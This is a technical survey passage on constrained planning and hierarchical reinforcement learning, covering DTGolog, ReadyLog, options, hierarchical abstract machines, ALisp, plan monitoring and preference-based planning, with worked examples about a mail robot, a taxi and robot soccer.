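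A ReadyLog program runs like ordinary code until it reaches the instruction solve(h, f, p), where h is a horizon, f is a reward function and p is a partial program. The interpreter then uses BestDo to compute a policy for p, and the robot follows this policy without replanning after each action.

The robot still has to notice when its plan no longer fits the situation. ReadyLog therefore inserts markers into the policy, each of which records a condition and whether it was true in the planner's model at that point. When the robot reaches a marker, it checks the condition again. If an opponent has taken the ball but the plan assumes the robot still has it, the robot abandons the policy and makes a new one. Checking a condition takes much less computation than searching the tree again.

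ReadyLog also updates the robot's world model in the background, so the program needs no explicit sensing instructions. In the simulated game, a complete update took more than 100 milliseconds, longer than a player had for each decision, so a program that waited for one would miss its turn.

The program for an attacking robot handles the obvious cases with fixed rules. If the robot can score, it shoots, and if it doesn't have the ball, it goes to get it. The program then calls solve with a horizon of four. The planner can choose to kick immediately, to dribble and then kick, or to dribble to one of several points on the field. When the ball is in a suitable position, the planner can also have the robot turn with the ball to one of four angles, after which either the robot or a supporting teammate goes for the ball and tries to shoot. The reward is high when the ball is in front of the opponents'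 goal and strongly negative when it is in front of the robot's own.

Over several competitions, planning with this program took between 0.17 and 2.1 seconds and averaged 0.5 seconds on robots with two 933 MHz processors each. Ferrein and Lakemeyer consider half a second acceptable in robot soccer but two seconds probably too long, because an opponent may have taken the ball by then. Their own robots could move at 2.5 to 3 metres per second, so an equally fast opponent could cover more than five metres during the slowest decision.

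These times come from a program that already constrains the planner heavily. Ferrein and Lakemeyer don't give times for the same situations without the constraints, so we can't estimate the saving as we can for the mail robot. The results do show that the method can work within the time limits of a real match, though not reliably.

Ferrein and Lakemeyer also used ReadyLog to control players in the computer game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Their program put guard conditions on the alternatives, so that a player considered collecting a health pack, for example, only if one was available. They report that these conditions reduced the search considerably.

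### Storing solutions to subtasks

Ferrein and Lakemeyer used *options* to try to avoid the slow decisions. They borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An option is a prewritten or learned subpolicy with a stopping condition, which the planner treats as one long action. In their version, the designer defines a subtask and the computer works out an optimal policy for it, which the planner can then use like a basic action in later plans.

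A robot in a maze of connected rooms illustrates the saving. At each step the robot can try to move in any of four directions, so a route of 12 steps has 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences of moves, even before counting the chance that a move goes wrong. If the robot instead has options such as "leave this room by the north door", and its route leads through three rooms with two doors each, the planner has only 2³ = 8 sequences to compare. The planner doesn't have to plan the steps inside a room, because the option already contains them.

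Ferrein and Lakemeyer report that the options they and Fritz added to ReadyLog in 2003 gave an exponential speed-up. But the method required an explicit list of the MDP's states. Such a list is short for a small maze, whereas the players and the ball on a soccer field can be in infinitely many positions.

Their later method starts from a general solution that doesn't depend on the current state. Before the match, the computer builds the search tree for a subtask but leaves the rewards and probabilities as formulas. It also keeps all the robot's choices in the tree, since it can't yet calculate which will be best. During the match, it fills in the numbers for the current situation and selects the best branches. It then saves the resulting policy with the state in a library, so the robot can look it up if the same state occurs again.

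The same state would almost never recur if the library stored exact positions. Ferrein and Lakemeyer therefore divided the field into cells and let the centre of each cell stand for every position inside it. They tested the method in simulated soccer with two options, one for getting past an opponent and the other for creating a chance to score:

| Method | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| Plan from the beginning | 0.1 seconds |
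| Fill in the stored tree | 0.08 seconds |
| Look up a saved policy | 0.01 seconds |

Building each general solution in advance took about 0.02 seconds. Filling in the tree saved only about 20% of the planning time, while looking up a policy saved about 90%. The true saving from a lookup may be larger, because the shortest measurable time was 0.01 seconds.

The lookup time applies only to states already in the library, and that test used a library filled during the previous test. In a new state, the robot needs the full 0.08 seconds. If half the states were new, the average would be 0.045 seconds, a little under half the time needed to plan from the beginning. With larger cells, states would repeat more often, but the robot would use the same policy in positions that might need different ones.

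The simulated players took only 0.1 seconds on average to decide, even without the library. The library was developed because the physical robots took two seconds per decision, but Ferrein and Lakemeyer don't report how long those robots took with it.

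## Can the open choices be learned when no model of the world exists?

DTGolog's planner needs the probability of every outcome before the robot moves. When a mail robot is new to a building, nobody may know how often Ray is in his office or how often a trip ends in the hallway. The robot can still make deliveries, keep track of the rewards, and learn from them which choices are best. This is reinforcement learning, in which the robot or program that acts is called the *agent*.

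An agent that starts with no guidance moves more or less at random and may take a very long time to find any reward. Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, showed how a partial program can shorten this search. The agent follows the program and learns only the choices the program leaves open.

### Hierarchical abstract machines

Parr and Russell wrote their partial programs as *hierarchical abstract machines* (HAMs). Each machine is a diagram of machine states with rules for moving from one to the next, and one machine can call another as a subroutine. A machine state is a position in the program, not a state of the world. There are four kinds:

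- an action state makes the agent perform an action in the world;
- a call state starts another machine;
- a choice state offers several next machine states without specifying which to take;
- a stop state ends the machine and returns control to the machine that called it.

After an action or a call, the next machine state can depend on what the agent observes. The mail-delivery program translates easily into this form. The choice of p becomes a choice state, deliverTo becomes a separate machine with four action states in a row, and the loop's test becomes a rule for moving to the next machine state.

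One of Parr and Russell's machines moves an agent along a hallway until it reaches an intersection or the end. When the agent meets an obstacle, the machine enters a choice state with two alternatives. The agent can follow the wall, which is quick but fails if the obstacle has a hollow facing the agent, or it can back away and go around, which always works in their maze but often wastes time. The programmer supplies both techniques, and the agent learns where each one works better.

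### Why only the choice points matter

Such an agent's next action depends on its machine state as well as the state of the world. For example, an agent in front of an obstacle may be about to choose a technique or may already be backing away. Parr and Russell therefore combine the world state s and the machine state m into a joint state [s, m].

In an action state, the agent acts, the world changes with its usual probabilities, and the machine moves to its next state. In a choice state, the agent's choice changes the machine state m but not the world state s, and earns no reward. Parr and Russell show that this process over joint states is itself an MDP, and that an optimal policy for it is the best completion of the program.

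A machine with 50 states in a world with 3,600 gives 180,000 pairs, but many of these never occur, and in most of the others the machine allows only one continuation, so there is nothing to learn. Parr and Russell remove both kinds of pair and keep only the choice points. If the mail robot chooses Ray at nine o'clock and faces its next choice at ten past, the reduced process treats everything in between as a single transition with one total reward.

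These jumps take different amounts of time, whereas every action in an MDP takes one step. The reduced process is therefore a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP), in which an action can last any number of steps. The value of a policy in the reduced process exactly equals the reward the agent can expect when it runs the program in the original world.

The machine state has to include the reason the current machine is running, since the best way to walk down a hallway may depend on what comes next. Parr and Russell handled this by making a separate copy of a machine for each place that calls it, which meant a machine could not call itself. Later versions keep a list of unfinished calls instead.

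### The learning rule

*Q-learning* is a standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of the total reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Parr and Russell's version keeps entries Q([s, m], a) only for the choices a at each choice point [s, m].

Between choice points, the agent maintains two running totals. The first, r_tot, is the reward since the last choice, and the second, γ_tot, is the discount that has built up over the same period. They start at 0 and 1. After each step with reward r, the agent updates them as follows, where γ is the discount factor for one step and the arrow means "becomes":

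r_tot ← r_tot + γ_tot × r

γ_tot ← γ_tot × γ

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over three steps, r_tot ends at 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and γ_tot at 0.729. When the agent reaches the next choice point [s′, m′], it corrects the entry for its previous choice:

Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α × ( r_tot + γ_tot × max_b Q([s′, m′], b) − Q([s, m], a) )

Here b ranges over the choices available at the new choice point, so the maximum is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The bracket contains the difference between the new evidence about choice a and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. The agent then resets the two totals to 0 and 1.

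We can apply the rule to the earlier example of Ray and Craig, where delivering to Ray first was worth 31.25 and there was no discounting, so γ_tot is 1. Suppose the robot has already learned that going to Craig second is worth 11.25. Its entry for "Ray first" is 30, and α is 0.1. On the first day, Ray is in and the robot earns 25. The new evidence is 25 + 11.25 = 36.25, so the entry rises to 30.625. On the second day, Ray is out, so the new evidence is only 11.25 and the entry falls to about 28.7.

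Ray is in on 80% of days. If the robot reduces α as it gains experience, the entry settles at 0.8 × 36.25 + 0.2 × 11.25 = 31.25, the value BestDo calculated. The robot doesn't need to be given the 0.8, because good and bad days occur in that proportion in its experience.

Parr and Russell prove that for any finite MDP and any machine, this method converges with probability 1 to the optimal choice at every choice point. The proof requires α to shrink at a suitable rate and the agent to keep exploring, so the mail robot must sometimes go to Craig first even when its table gives a higher value to going to Ray first. Unlike a planner with a model, a learner has to make a bad choice, probably more than once, to find out that it is bad. The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

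### Learning a maze with and without the machine

Parr and Russell tested the method in a simulated maze with about 3,600 states. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent sideways. The agent earns 5 points for reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.999.

The maze program has three levels. The top level chooses one of the four directions, then chooses again at each intersection or corner. The middle level moves the agent along the hallway and, at each obstacle, chooses between two ways of backing off and two ways of following the wall. The bottom level carries out these manoeuvres step by step.

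They first gave the computer a full model of the maze and solved it by policy iteration, a planning method that improves a policy repeatedly until no change helps. Then they took the model away and compared their learning method with ordinary Q-learning, averaging over ten runs:

| Method | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a model | 4,544 seconds | 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the reduced process |
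| Learning without a model | 9,000,000 iterations | 270,000 iterations |

The learning figures are the numbers of iterations each method needed to reach the same level of performance. The machine reduced this number by a factor of about 33. If each iteration took one second on a real robot, the robot would need 75 hours of practice with the machine and 104 days without it. The machine made planning only about four times faster overall, because most of the time went into building the reduced process, which the learner skips.

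With enough experience, ordinary Q-learning should do at least as well as the constrained learner, because it can learn any policy for the maze. But after 20 million iterations its policy was still worse. Even if it would eventually learn a better policy, that may be of little use for a robot with limited time to learn.

The experiment covers one maze and one program, which Parr and Russell wrote for mazes of that kind. The figures don't include the time they spent writing it, and they acknowledge that the speed-up reflects the knowledge they put into the program. They also note that known techniques could make the ordinary Q-learner faster, though these would help the constrained learner too.

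### From machines to ordinary programs

Diagrams of this kind are tedious to write for larger tasks. Andre and Russell (2000), in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a robot that should clean its camera lens whenever the lens gets dirty. In the original language, the programmer has to insert a test for dirt after every state of every machine. A machine that crosses a room from north to south also can't cross it from east to west, so each direction needs a separate machine.

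Andre and Russell added features that are standard in ordinary programming languages. Subroutines accept parameters, so a single machine can cross a room in any direction. Memory variables store facts for later use. An interrupt suspends the current activity, for example to clean the lens, and then resumes it. An abort ends the activity, for instance when the battery runs low.

They tried the extended language on a simulated robot that delivers mail and earns extra rewards for patrolling four locations. It must also recharge its battery, clean its lens and decide when to risk moving fast. Their program needed 9 machines, compared with 63 in the original language. The world has 38,400 states, but the program leaves only 7,816 choice points, so the learner had to estimate 15,800 Q-values instead of 307,200. It learned far faster than ordinary Q-learning. An equivalent program in the original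 language would have given the same reduction, so the new features only saved the programmer work.

The robot also learned to wait in the mail room when there was no mail, although its programmers had assumed it would patrol. Under the rewards they had set, waiting was better because it avoided delays in delivery. The program required the robot to navigate to a patrol location but left the route open, and the robot learned to use its route choices to stay where it was. When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent this, the robot patrolled as intended but earned less reward. They suggest that designers should examine what an agent has learned and then adjust the program.

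The next step was to let programmers write in an ordinary programming language. *ALisp*, which Andre and Russell (2002) presented in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is essentially the language Lisp with added instructions for open choices. This ALisp program for a taxi, in readable form, comes from Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*:

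```
repeat until the episode ends:
    choose p from the waiting passengers
    navigate(p's location); pick up p
    navigate(p's destination); drop off p

procedure navigate(place):
    while the taxi is not at place:
        choose d from north, south, east, west: move d
```

The program leaves open which passenger to serve and which way to drive. It fixes the order of the four stages, much as the mail-delivery program does.

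### Splitting a value into parts

When the taxi chooses a direction, the full Q-value of that choice covers all the reward the taxi will earn from then on, so it depends on where every waiting passenger is, where each one wants to go and how much each one pays. A learner that used all of this information would have to relearn how to drive to the station for every possible set of passengers.

ALisp avoids this by splitting the Q-value into three parts:

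Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

- Q_r is the expected reward while the agent carries out the choice;
- Q_c is the expected reward after that, until the current subroutine ends;
- Q_e is the expected reward after the subroutine ends.

For a choice of direction, Q_r is the fixed penalty for one move. Q_c is the penalty for the rest of the drive, which depends only on the taxi's position and its target. Q_e depends on all the passengers, but the taxi can ignore it when choosing a direction because the drive always ends at the target, which makes Q_e the same for every direction. On a grid of 6 by 6 squares, the navigation subroutine then needs at most 36 × 36 × 4 = 5,184 values, however many passengers there are.

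This works only if the route has no later effects. If the taxi can run out of fuel, a longer route leaves less fuel for the next passenger, so Q_e differs between directions. The choice of passenger affects Q_e even when fuel is unlimited, because it determines where the taxi ends up.

### The best subtask and the best program

Some methods leave out Q_e everywhere. The best known, Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ, is designed for *recursive optimality*, in which each subroutine is as good as possible by its own measure, regardless of what the agent will do next. ALisp is designed for *hierarchical optimality*, meaning the best policy that the whole program allows.

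A robot in a room with two doors shows the difference. Its program is "leave the room; go to Ray's office", which leaves the choice of door open, and the robot loses 1 point for every step. The west door is 3 steps from the robot and 8 from Ray's office, while the east door is 5 steps from the robot and 2 from the office.

| Door | Until the robot leaves the room (Q_r + Q_c) | Afterwards (Q_e) | Total |
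|---|---|---|---|
| West | −3 | −8 | −11 |
| East | −5 | −2 | −7 |

A recursively optimal robot goes west, because that is the cheapest way to leave the room. A hierarchically optimal robot goes east.

Recursive optimality has practical advantages. The robot can learn once how to leave the room and use the result in every task, and it has fewer values to estimate. With MAXQ, the designer can also correct the choice of door by adding an artificial reward for leaving by the east door. But then the designer has to know in advance which door is better, and that depends on the destination.

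Marthi and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a taxi world with two passengers and 15,552 states. The recursively optimal learner ended up with a slightly worse policy. It took generous passengers to remote places too often, because it chose passengers without considering how far it would then be from the next one.

They also developed a way to include Q_e without learning it directly. Each subroutine learns the probability of ending in each possible state, and the calling program supplies the values of those states. In the example with the doors, the subroutine for leaving the room would learn which door each route leads to, and the calling program would supply −8 for the west door and −2 for the east. In the taxi world, this method learned slightly faster than estimating Q_e directly.

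The advantage grows when the world contains facts that affect the reward but not which choice is best. In another test, traffic changed after each trip, and heavy traffic meant a toll. The choice of passenger had no effect on the traffic, so the taxi could ignore traffic when choosing. A learner that took advantage of this learned as quickly as it had without any traffic, while one that didn't had trouble learning which passenger to take.

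Marthi and colleagues found no exact method that stays compact in every case. For example, suppose traffic changes every minute and the taxi can take a dangerous shortcut. The best plan may be to take the shortcut only if traffic gets worse during the trip, so even the taxi's choice of direction depends on the traffic.

### Several agents under one program

Another difficulty arises when one program controls several bodies at once. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) extended ALisp to programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time. In his conference talk *Life* (2013), Russell explained the language with a computer game in which peasants gather gold and wood. Each peasant has its own thread, which may choose a forest or a direction while the other threads make their own choices.

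Since peasants can collide, the program has to evaluate their choices jointly. Each peasant has seven basic actions, so 15 peasants have 7¹⁵, or almost five trillion, joint actions at every step. Partial programs reduce this number because only some of the peasants are at a choice point at any moment, while the others are partway through a task, such as dropping off gold, and have nothing to decide.

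But a single shared reward makes learning slow. If one peasant brings back gold while another does nothing, both get credit, and the idle peasant's inactivity appears to have paid off. Russell describes learning under these conditions as hopelessly slow with many peasants. The solution was to split the reward between the threads, so that a peasant's thread gets a reward only when that peasant delivers something or collides with another. Each thread j then learns its own function Q_j, and the program makes the joint choice with the highest sum:

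Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n

Each Q_j estimates the reward that thread j will receive if all the threads follow the same joint policy. The sum of the Q_j is therefore the expected reward of the whole group, and a peasant that blocks the others lowers it even if its own deliveries go well. Separating the rewards by thread also lets the program split each thread's value by subroutine, as in the taxi example.

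### Choices without an action in between

Programs with many levels often contain consecutive choices with no action between them. In a taxi program that leaves the order of the stages open, the taxi first chooses between fetching a passenger and delivering one. If it chooses to fetch, it next chooses the direction of its first move, but it hasn't yet moved or received any reward. Bai and Russell (2017), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*, call the step between two such choices an *internal transition*.

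The value of the first choice is then exactly the value of the best second choice:

Q([s, m], a) = max_b Q([s, m′], b)

The ordinary learning rule doesn't use this equation and learns the entry for the first choice from experience, like any other. Bai and Russell used a learning rate of 0.125, so each update closes only an eighth of the gap between the two sides. Their method detects internal transitions as the program runs, and from then on calculates the left side from the right. It also records which tests the program made between the two choices. If those tests give the same results again, the program reaches the same next choice point, so the agent can apply what it has found to states it has never visited.

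In a taxi world, the new method learned significantly faster than Parr and Russell's method, averaged over 400 runs. Both methods used programs that specified the order of driving and picking up, which the MAXQ learners in the same test had to discover.

Bai and Russell then turned to a simulated soccer exercise in which three keepers try to keep the ball away from two opponents. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and a player has to act every 100 milliseconds. Each keeper runs a copy of the same program. A keeper with the ball chooses whether to hold it or pass, and if it passes, to whom and how fast. The keeper that can reach a loose ball first always goes for it. The others choose to stay or to move in one of four directions at one of two speeds.

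The researchers compared this with a learner that chose only between holding and passing, and used a hand-written routine for moving into open space. The machine-based learner had to discover where to move. It overtook the other learner after about 15 hours of training, and the version that used internal transitions did best. Leaving movement open apparently slowed learning at first but allowed better play later. The result comes from one setup, with opponents that followed a fixed policy. Bai and Russell believed their work was the first use of hierarchical machines in a very complex domain, twenty years after Parr and Russell's maze.

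### Restricting the agent or giving it more actions

The learner with the hand-written routine used options, the long actions that Ferrein and Lakemeyer borrowed for their soccer robots. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) developed options as another way to give an agent prior knowledge. An option has a policy, a stopping condition and a set of states in which the agent may start it (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2001). For example, the agent could start the option "walk to the north door" anywhere in the room, and the option would stop at the door. An agent can learn with options using the same update rule as with a hierarchical machine, because an option also lasts for a varying number of steps.

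A machine can rule out the optimal policy, whereas adding options to the basic actions keeps every existing policy available. Parr and Russell mention a very simple machine that repeatedly chooses between right and down. If the only way to the goal includes a step to the left, an agent with this machine will never reach it, however long it learns. An agent that has options in addition to its basic actions can still take that step.

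Options don't shrink the problem either. In a maze with 3,600 states and four basic actions, an ordinary Q-learner has 14,400 values to estimate. If the designer adds four options that can start anywhere, it has 28,800. Options can still speed up learning, because a single choice can take the agent a long way towards the goal. But a badly chosen option gives the agent one more thing to try, which sometimes slows learning.

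This guarantee holds only if the agent can still choose its basic actions. In the soccer exercise, the players could choose only among prewritten skills such as passing and holding, so they could not learn a better way of kicking the ball.

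## What adapts without reprogramming when the model or the objective changes?

Boutilier and colleagues claim that with DTGolog, nobody has to reprogram the robot when its environment or objectives change. In their mail robot example, Ray had high priority and Craig low priority, and DTGolog scheduled Ray's delivery first. When they lowered the probability that Ray was in his office and ran the same program again, DTGolog scheduled Craig's first. Without the planner, they argue, somebody would have had to change the control program.

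They report only that the order changed. The earlier example with Ray and Craig is simple enough to work out exactly when the order changes and what else would change it.

### When Craig goes first

In that example each round trip takes 10 minutes, Ray's mail is worth 30 − t and Craig's is worth 20 − 0.5t. Ray is in with probability 0.8 and Craig with probability 0.9, and the robot goes to Ray first. If Ray's probability falls to 0.3, the values become:

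- Ray first: 0.3 × 25 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 7.5 + 11.25 = 18.75
- Craig first: 0.9 × 17.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 15.75 + 4.5 = 20.25

The robot now goes to Craig first, with the same program.

To find the point at which the order reverses, consider what it costs to make each man wait. Whoever comes second gets his mail 10 minutes later. Ray's mail loses 1 point per minute, but the loss only matters if he is in, so making him wait costs 10p points on average, where p is the probability that he is in. Making Craig wait costs 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 points. Ray should go first if 10p is more than 4.5, so the order reverses at p = 0.45. In general, when the trips take equally long, the robot should start with the person for whom

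probability of being in × points lost per minute

is higher. The starting values of 30 and 20 don't appear in this rule. The table gives the effect of several changes, each made separately to the original example:

| Change | Ray first | Craig first | The robot starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 27.75 | Ray |
| Ray is in with probability 0.3 | 18.75 | 20.25 | Craig |
| Craig's mail is worth 20 − t | 24.5 | 25.5 | Craig |
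| Craig's mail is worth 40 − 0.5t | 49.25 | 45.75 | Ray |
| The round trip to Ray takes 20 minutes | 22.75 | 23.75 | Craig |

In the fourth row, Craig's mail is worth 20 points more at any given time, but delivering to Ray first is still better by the same 3.5 points, because the robot will visit both men anyway and Craig's mail loses no more by waiting than it did before. A designer who wants Craig served sooner has to make the reward for his mail fall faster. A higher starting value affects the order only if the second delivery might earn nothing, for instance because of a deadline or a short horizon.

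A programmer who had worked out this rule could replace the planner here with one line of code that sorts people by probability times rate of loss, and it would adapt to a new probability just as well. The planner's advantage is that nobody has to derive the rule or notice when it stops working. Suppose a courier leaves after 12 minutes and Craig's mail is worthless after that. The sorting rule would still send the robot to Ray first, for a total of 20 points. BestDo would find that going to Craig first is worth 27.75.

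### What stays fixed

New probabilities and rewards can change the robot's behaviour only at the choice points. If Craig moves into the office next to Ray's, the planner takes the new travel times into account, but the robot still returns to the mailroom between the two deliveries because deliverTo requires it.

The guard also still allows only one attempt per person. If Ray starts coming to work late, the planner can move his delivery to the end of the round, but it can't schedule an early attempt and a second one later. The set of alternatives doesn't grow by itself either, so a new colleague gets no mail until somebody adds her to the list of people the program chooses from.

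Precomputed options can become outdated without any visible error. Suppose a robot has an option for leaving a room, computed when both doors were usually open. If one door is now usually locked, the planner can choose a different option, but the steps inside this one will still be based on the old probabilities until someone recomputes it. The soccer robots' library of saved policies has the same weakness. Their stored search trees should adapt better, because the rewards and probabilities in them are still formulas when the match begins.

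Someone also has to supply the new numbers. In the demonstration, the experimenters changed Ray's probability themselves. A robot whose model still has 0.8 keeps going to Ray first and loses 1.5 points per round if the true probability is 0.3.

The robot could estimate the probability from its own record of deliveries, since it tries Ray once per round in either order. But the estimate may be slow to reflect a change in Ray's habits. Suppose Ray took his mail on 80 of the first 100 visits and is now in only 30% of the time. The average over all visits would typically need another 234 visits to fall below 0.45. An average over the last 20 visits would need about 15, though it would also react more to chance runs of absences. The learners in the previous section also get their numbers from experience, but they have to relearn the value of each affected choice, whereas a planner can recalculate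 all of its choices from one corrected probability.

### When the world changes during a plan

In the cases so far, the numbers changed between rounds, but a robot may also discover that its model is wrong while it is carrying out a policy. Soutchanski's on-line interpreter replans after every action anyway, whereas ReadyLog, the language of the soccer robots, keeps the policy and uses its markers to detect when an assumption has failed.

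*On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog for Unpredictable Domains* (Ferrein, Fritz and Lakemeyer) explains why the markers are necessary. The paper's program contains an instruction of the form "if the ball is reachable, intercept it, otherwise do something else". The planner evaluates this test in its model of the next few seconds. If the test is true there, the planner puts only "intercept" into the policy and leaves out the test. An opponent may be blocking the way by the time the robot gets to this action, but an ordinary policy contains no instruction to check.

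A marker before the action restores the missing test, so the robot abandons the rest of the policy if the ball is no longer reachable. Actions don't need markers for their own preconditions, because the interpreter can recheck these just before executing the action.

Abandoning the whole plan is crude, but Ferrein and colleagues consider it right for soccer, because the planned dribble and shot make no sense if the robot fails to get the ball. The new plan comes from the rest of the program, which in their case is a loop that calls the planner again for as long as the game continues. If a programmer called the planner only once for a whole mail round, with no loop around the call, the robot would stop delivering at the first failed marker.

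Their team used this system at the 2003 RoboCup world championships, where it scored 13 goals and came 10th out of 24. They didn't run the same team without markers, so the result gives little evidence of how much the markers helped.

Markers also don't detect some changes that matter. Suppose Ray's calendar shows a new meeting just before the robot leaves the mailroom, which lowers the probability that he is in from 0.8 to 0.3. Ray still has mail waiting and the robot still hasn't tried him, so every condition in the program has the value predicted during planning. The robot goes to Ray first, although going to Craig first would now be better.

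### Is it worth planning again?

To catch such cases, the robot has to check whether its plan is still optimal as well as feasible. It could replan after every unexpected observation, but most surprises don't affect the decision. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, developed a check that is faster than replanning for plans made of deterministic actions.

Their method saves work that the planner has already done. While searching for the best plan, the planner also considers alternatives and rejects them. The method stores these alternatives with each step of the plan. For each one, it also stores a formula for its cost and the conditions under which it is possible, both expressed in terms of the facts before that step. When the robot observes something unexpected, the method does the following:

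1. It lists the facts that differ from what the planner predicted.
2. It checks whether the current plan still reaches the goal, and plans again if it doesn't.
3. It recalculates only those formulas and conditions that mention a changed fact.
4. If a possible alternative now looks cheaper than the current plan, it plans again. Otherwise the robot continues.

One of their examples is an agent that buys goods at one of two markets. Suppose, with invented numbers, the first market costs 10 in driving and 3 per item, and the second 16 in driving and 2 per item. For four items the first market is cheaper, at 22 against 24. If the order rises to five items, the check recalculates the costs as 25 and 26, and the agent continues to the first market. If it rises to eight, the costs are 34 and 32, so the agent plans again. The formulas don't include markets the planner never considered, so a price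 change at one of those does not affect the check.

Fritz and McIlraith prove that whenever the method continues with a plan, that plan is still optimal. However, the method may sometimes replan only to arrive at the same plan. This can happen because a stored alternative may be only the beginning of a plan, with an optimistic estimate for the rest that makes it look better than it would turn out to be.

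In a test of the method on 2,574 cases of the shopping problem, each with one fact changed, the check confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found that the plan no longer worked in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, but the old plan was still the best in 340 of these. On average, the check was about 209 times as fast as planning from scratch, and it was slower in only 8 cases.

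The overall time saving is smaller than this factor suggests, because the agent still has to replan after 789 of the 2,574 checks. If planning takes about the same time in each case, checking first cuts the total time to a little under a third. That proportion depends on how often a surprise requires replanning, and the researchers generated the surprises systematically instead of recording them from a working robot.

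*Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) extends the idea to policies for MDPs, where a robot can end up in an unexpected state because the model is wrong or because the planner ignored an unlikely outcome. For the mail robot, the stored formulas would be 25p + 11.25 for Ray first and 15.75 + 15p for Craig first. If p fell to 0.6, the robot would recalculate two numbers and continue, and if it fell to 0.3, the robot would plan again. The world can also change before the planner has finished. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) handles this by separating relevant changes from irrelevant ones and updating the existing search tree where necessary.

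A new plan can use only the choices that remain in the program. Suppose that half a minute after setting off for Ray's office, the robot learns that Ray's probability has fallen to 0.3. Turning back and serving Craig first would be worth 19.5, compared with 18.75 for continuing. But deliverTo has no choice point between leaving the mailroom and reaching the office, so the robot continues however often it replans. After a full minute the two options are worth the same, and from then on the robot should continue anyway.

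Checks can also take time or cost money. According to *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, the value of a check depends on the odds that its result will change the plan, and on how good the best plan is without it. Imagine that the robot can phone Ray before setting off and find out for certain whether he will be in that morning:

| Probability that Ray is in | Value without the call | Value with the call | Gain |
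|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31.25 | 32.15 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 | 22.5 | 24.975 | 2.475 |
| 0.3 | 20.25 | 21.9 | 1.65 |

The call helps most when Ray's probability is 0.45, because without it the two orders are equally good. If the call delays the round by a minute, the robot loses 0.9 points at that probability, and the call is still worthwhile. At 0.8 the robot would lose 1.25 points, so it should leave without calling.

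### Preferences without numbers

The objective can also change because the robot or program starts working for someone else. Travel agents do much the same job for every customer, but each customer wants something different. *Decision-Theoretic GOLOG with Qualitative Preferences* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2006) describes Fiona, a customer travelling from Toronto to Edinburgh for work. A reward function can easily express that she wants cheap flights and would pay $100 more for a direct one. She would also rather not change planes at London Heathrow, where a strike once left her stranded.

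Fiona would find it hard to assign a numerical value to avoiding Heathrow. The preference also concerns the whole trip, whereas an ordinary MDP reward depends only on the current state and perhaps the latest action. Fritz and McIlraith therefore let users state such preferences in a logical language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their system translates each preference into a small Golog program that allows exactly the courses of action, up to a chosen horizon, that satisfy it.

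The translation works one step at a time. At each step, it determines which actions the preference allows now and what remains to be satisfied later. Take the preference "never be at Heathrow, and go sightseeing at some point", with a horizon of two actions. In readable form, the result is:

```
either:
    test: not at Heathrow
    go sightseeing
    test: not at Heathrow
    stop here, or do any action and test again: not at Heathrow
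or:
    test: not at Heathrow
    do any action
    test: not at Heathrow
    go sightseeing
    test: not at Heathrow
```

The system then runs this program in step with the original travel program and keeps only the courses of action that both allow. If none of them can succeed, it drops the preference and uses the original program alone.

A user can also rank several preferences. In one of Fritz and McIlraith's examples, the travel program offers a choice between driving and flying. The user most wants to avoid ending up poor, and also wants never to drive. Flying is too expensive, so no course of action in the program satisfies both preferences. The system drops the second and chooses to drive. Walking would satisfy both, but the program doesn't offer it, and a preference can only remove alternatives from a program.

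The planner picks the plan with the highest expected reward from among those that best satisfy the stated preferences, so no amount of reward can outweigh a preference. Fiona's planner would choose a $2,000 flight through Amsterdam over a $700 flight through Heathrow, though she may not have meant her preference to be that strict. Fritz and McIlraith note that other rankings would be easy to build in. If Fiona can put a price on avoiding Heathrow, the programmer could record in the state whether she has passed through it and, if so, subtract that price from the reward.

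The system drops a preference only when the program has zero probability of being completed under it. A 1% chance of success, as with the master key in the earlier example, is enough to keep the preference. Fritz and McIlraith mention that a designer could require a higher probability instead.

They built a working travel planner that looked up flights and hotels on Yahoo's travel site. For a trip like Fiona's, it made more than 800 queries and considered 36,450 combinations of dates, flights and rooms. They report no planning times and didn't test the planner with customers. They prove that the translation is correct, so another customer's wishes can replace Fiona's without changing the travel program, as long as the program already allows a trip the new customer would like.

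## What is lost when the program fixes too much?

If a program excludes the best policy, the planner returns the best one the program allows, and its output doesn't show that a better one exists.

### Why a constraint cannot raise the value

Suppose a programmer adds a constraint to a program. Let Π be the set of policies that the program allowed before and Π′ the set that it allows afterwards. Every policy in Π′ is also in Π, so the best policy in Π′ is one of the candidates for the best in Π, and

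max over Π′ of V(π) ≤ max over Π of V(π)

The constraint can lower the value of the best completion or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The *constraint loss* of a program is the difference between the value of an optimal policy for the whole MDP, V*, and the value of the program's best completion:

constraint loss = V* − V(best completion)

This argument assumes that the planner finds the exact maximum and that the model and reward are correct. Parr and Russell's maze learner did better with constraints because without them it had not found the maximum after 20 million iterations.

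The constraint must also do nothing except remove policies. If a guard blocks every continuation, Stop replaces them, and stopping can have a higher value than a delivery that loses points.

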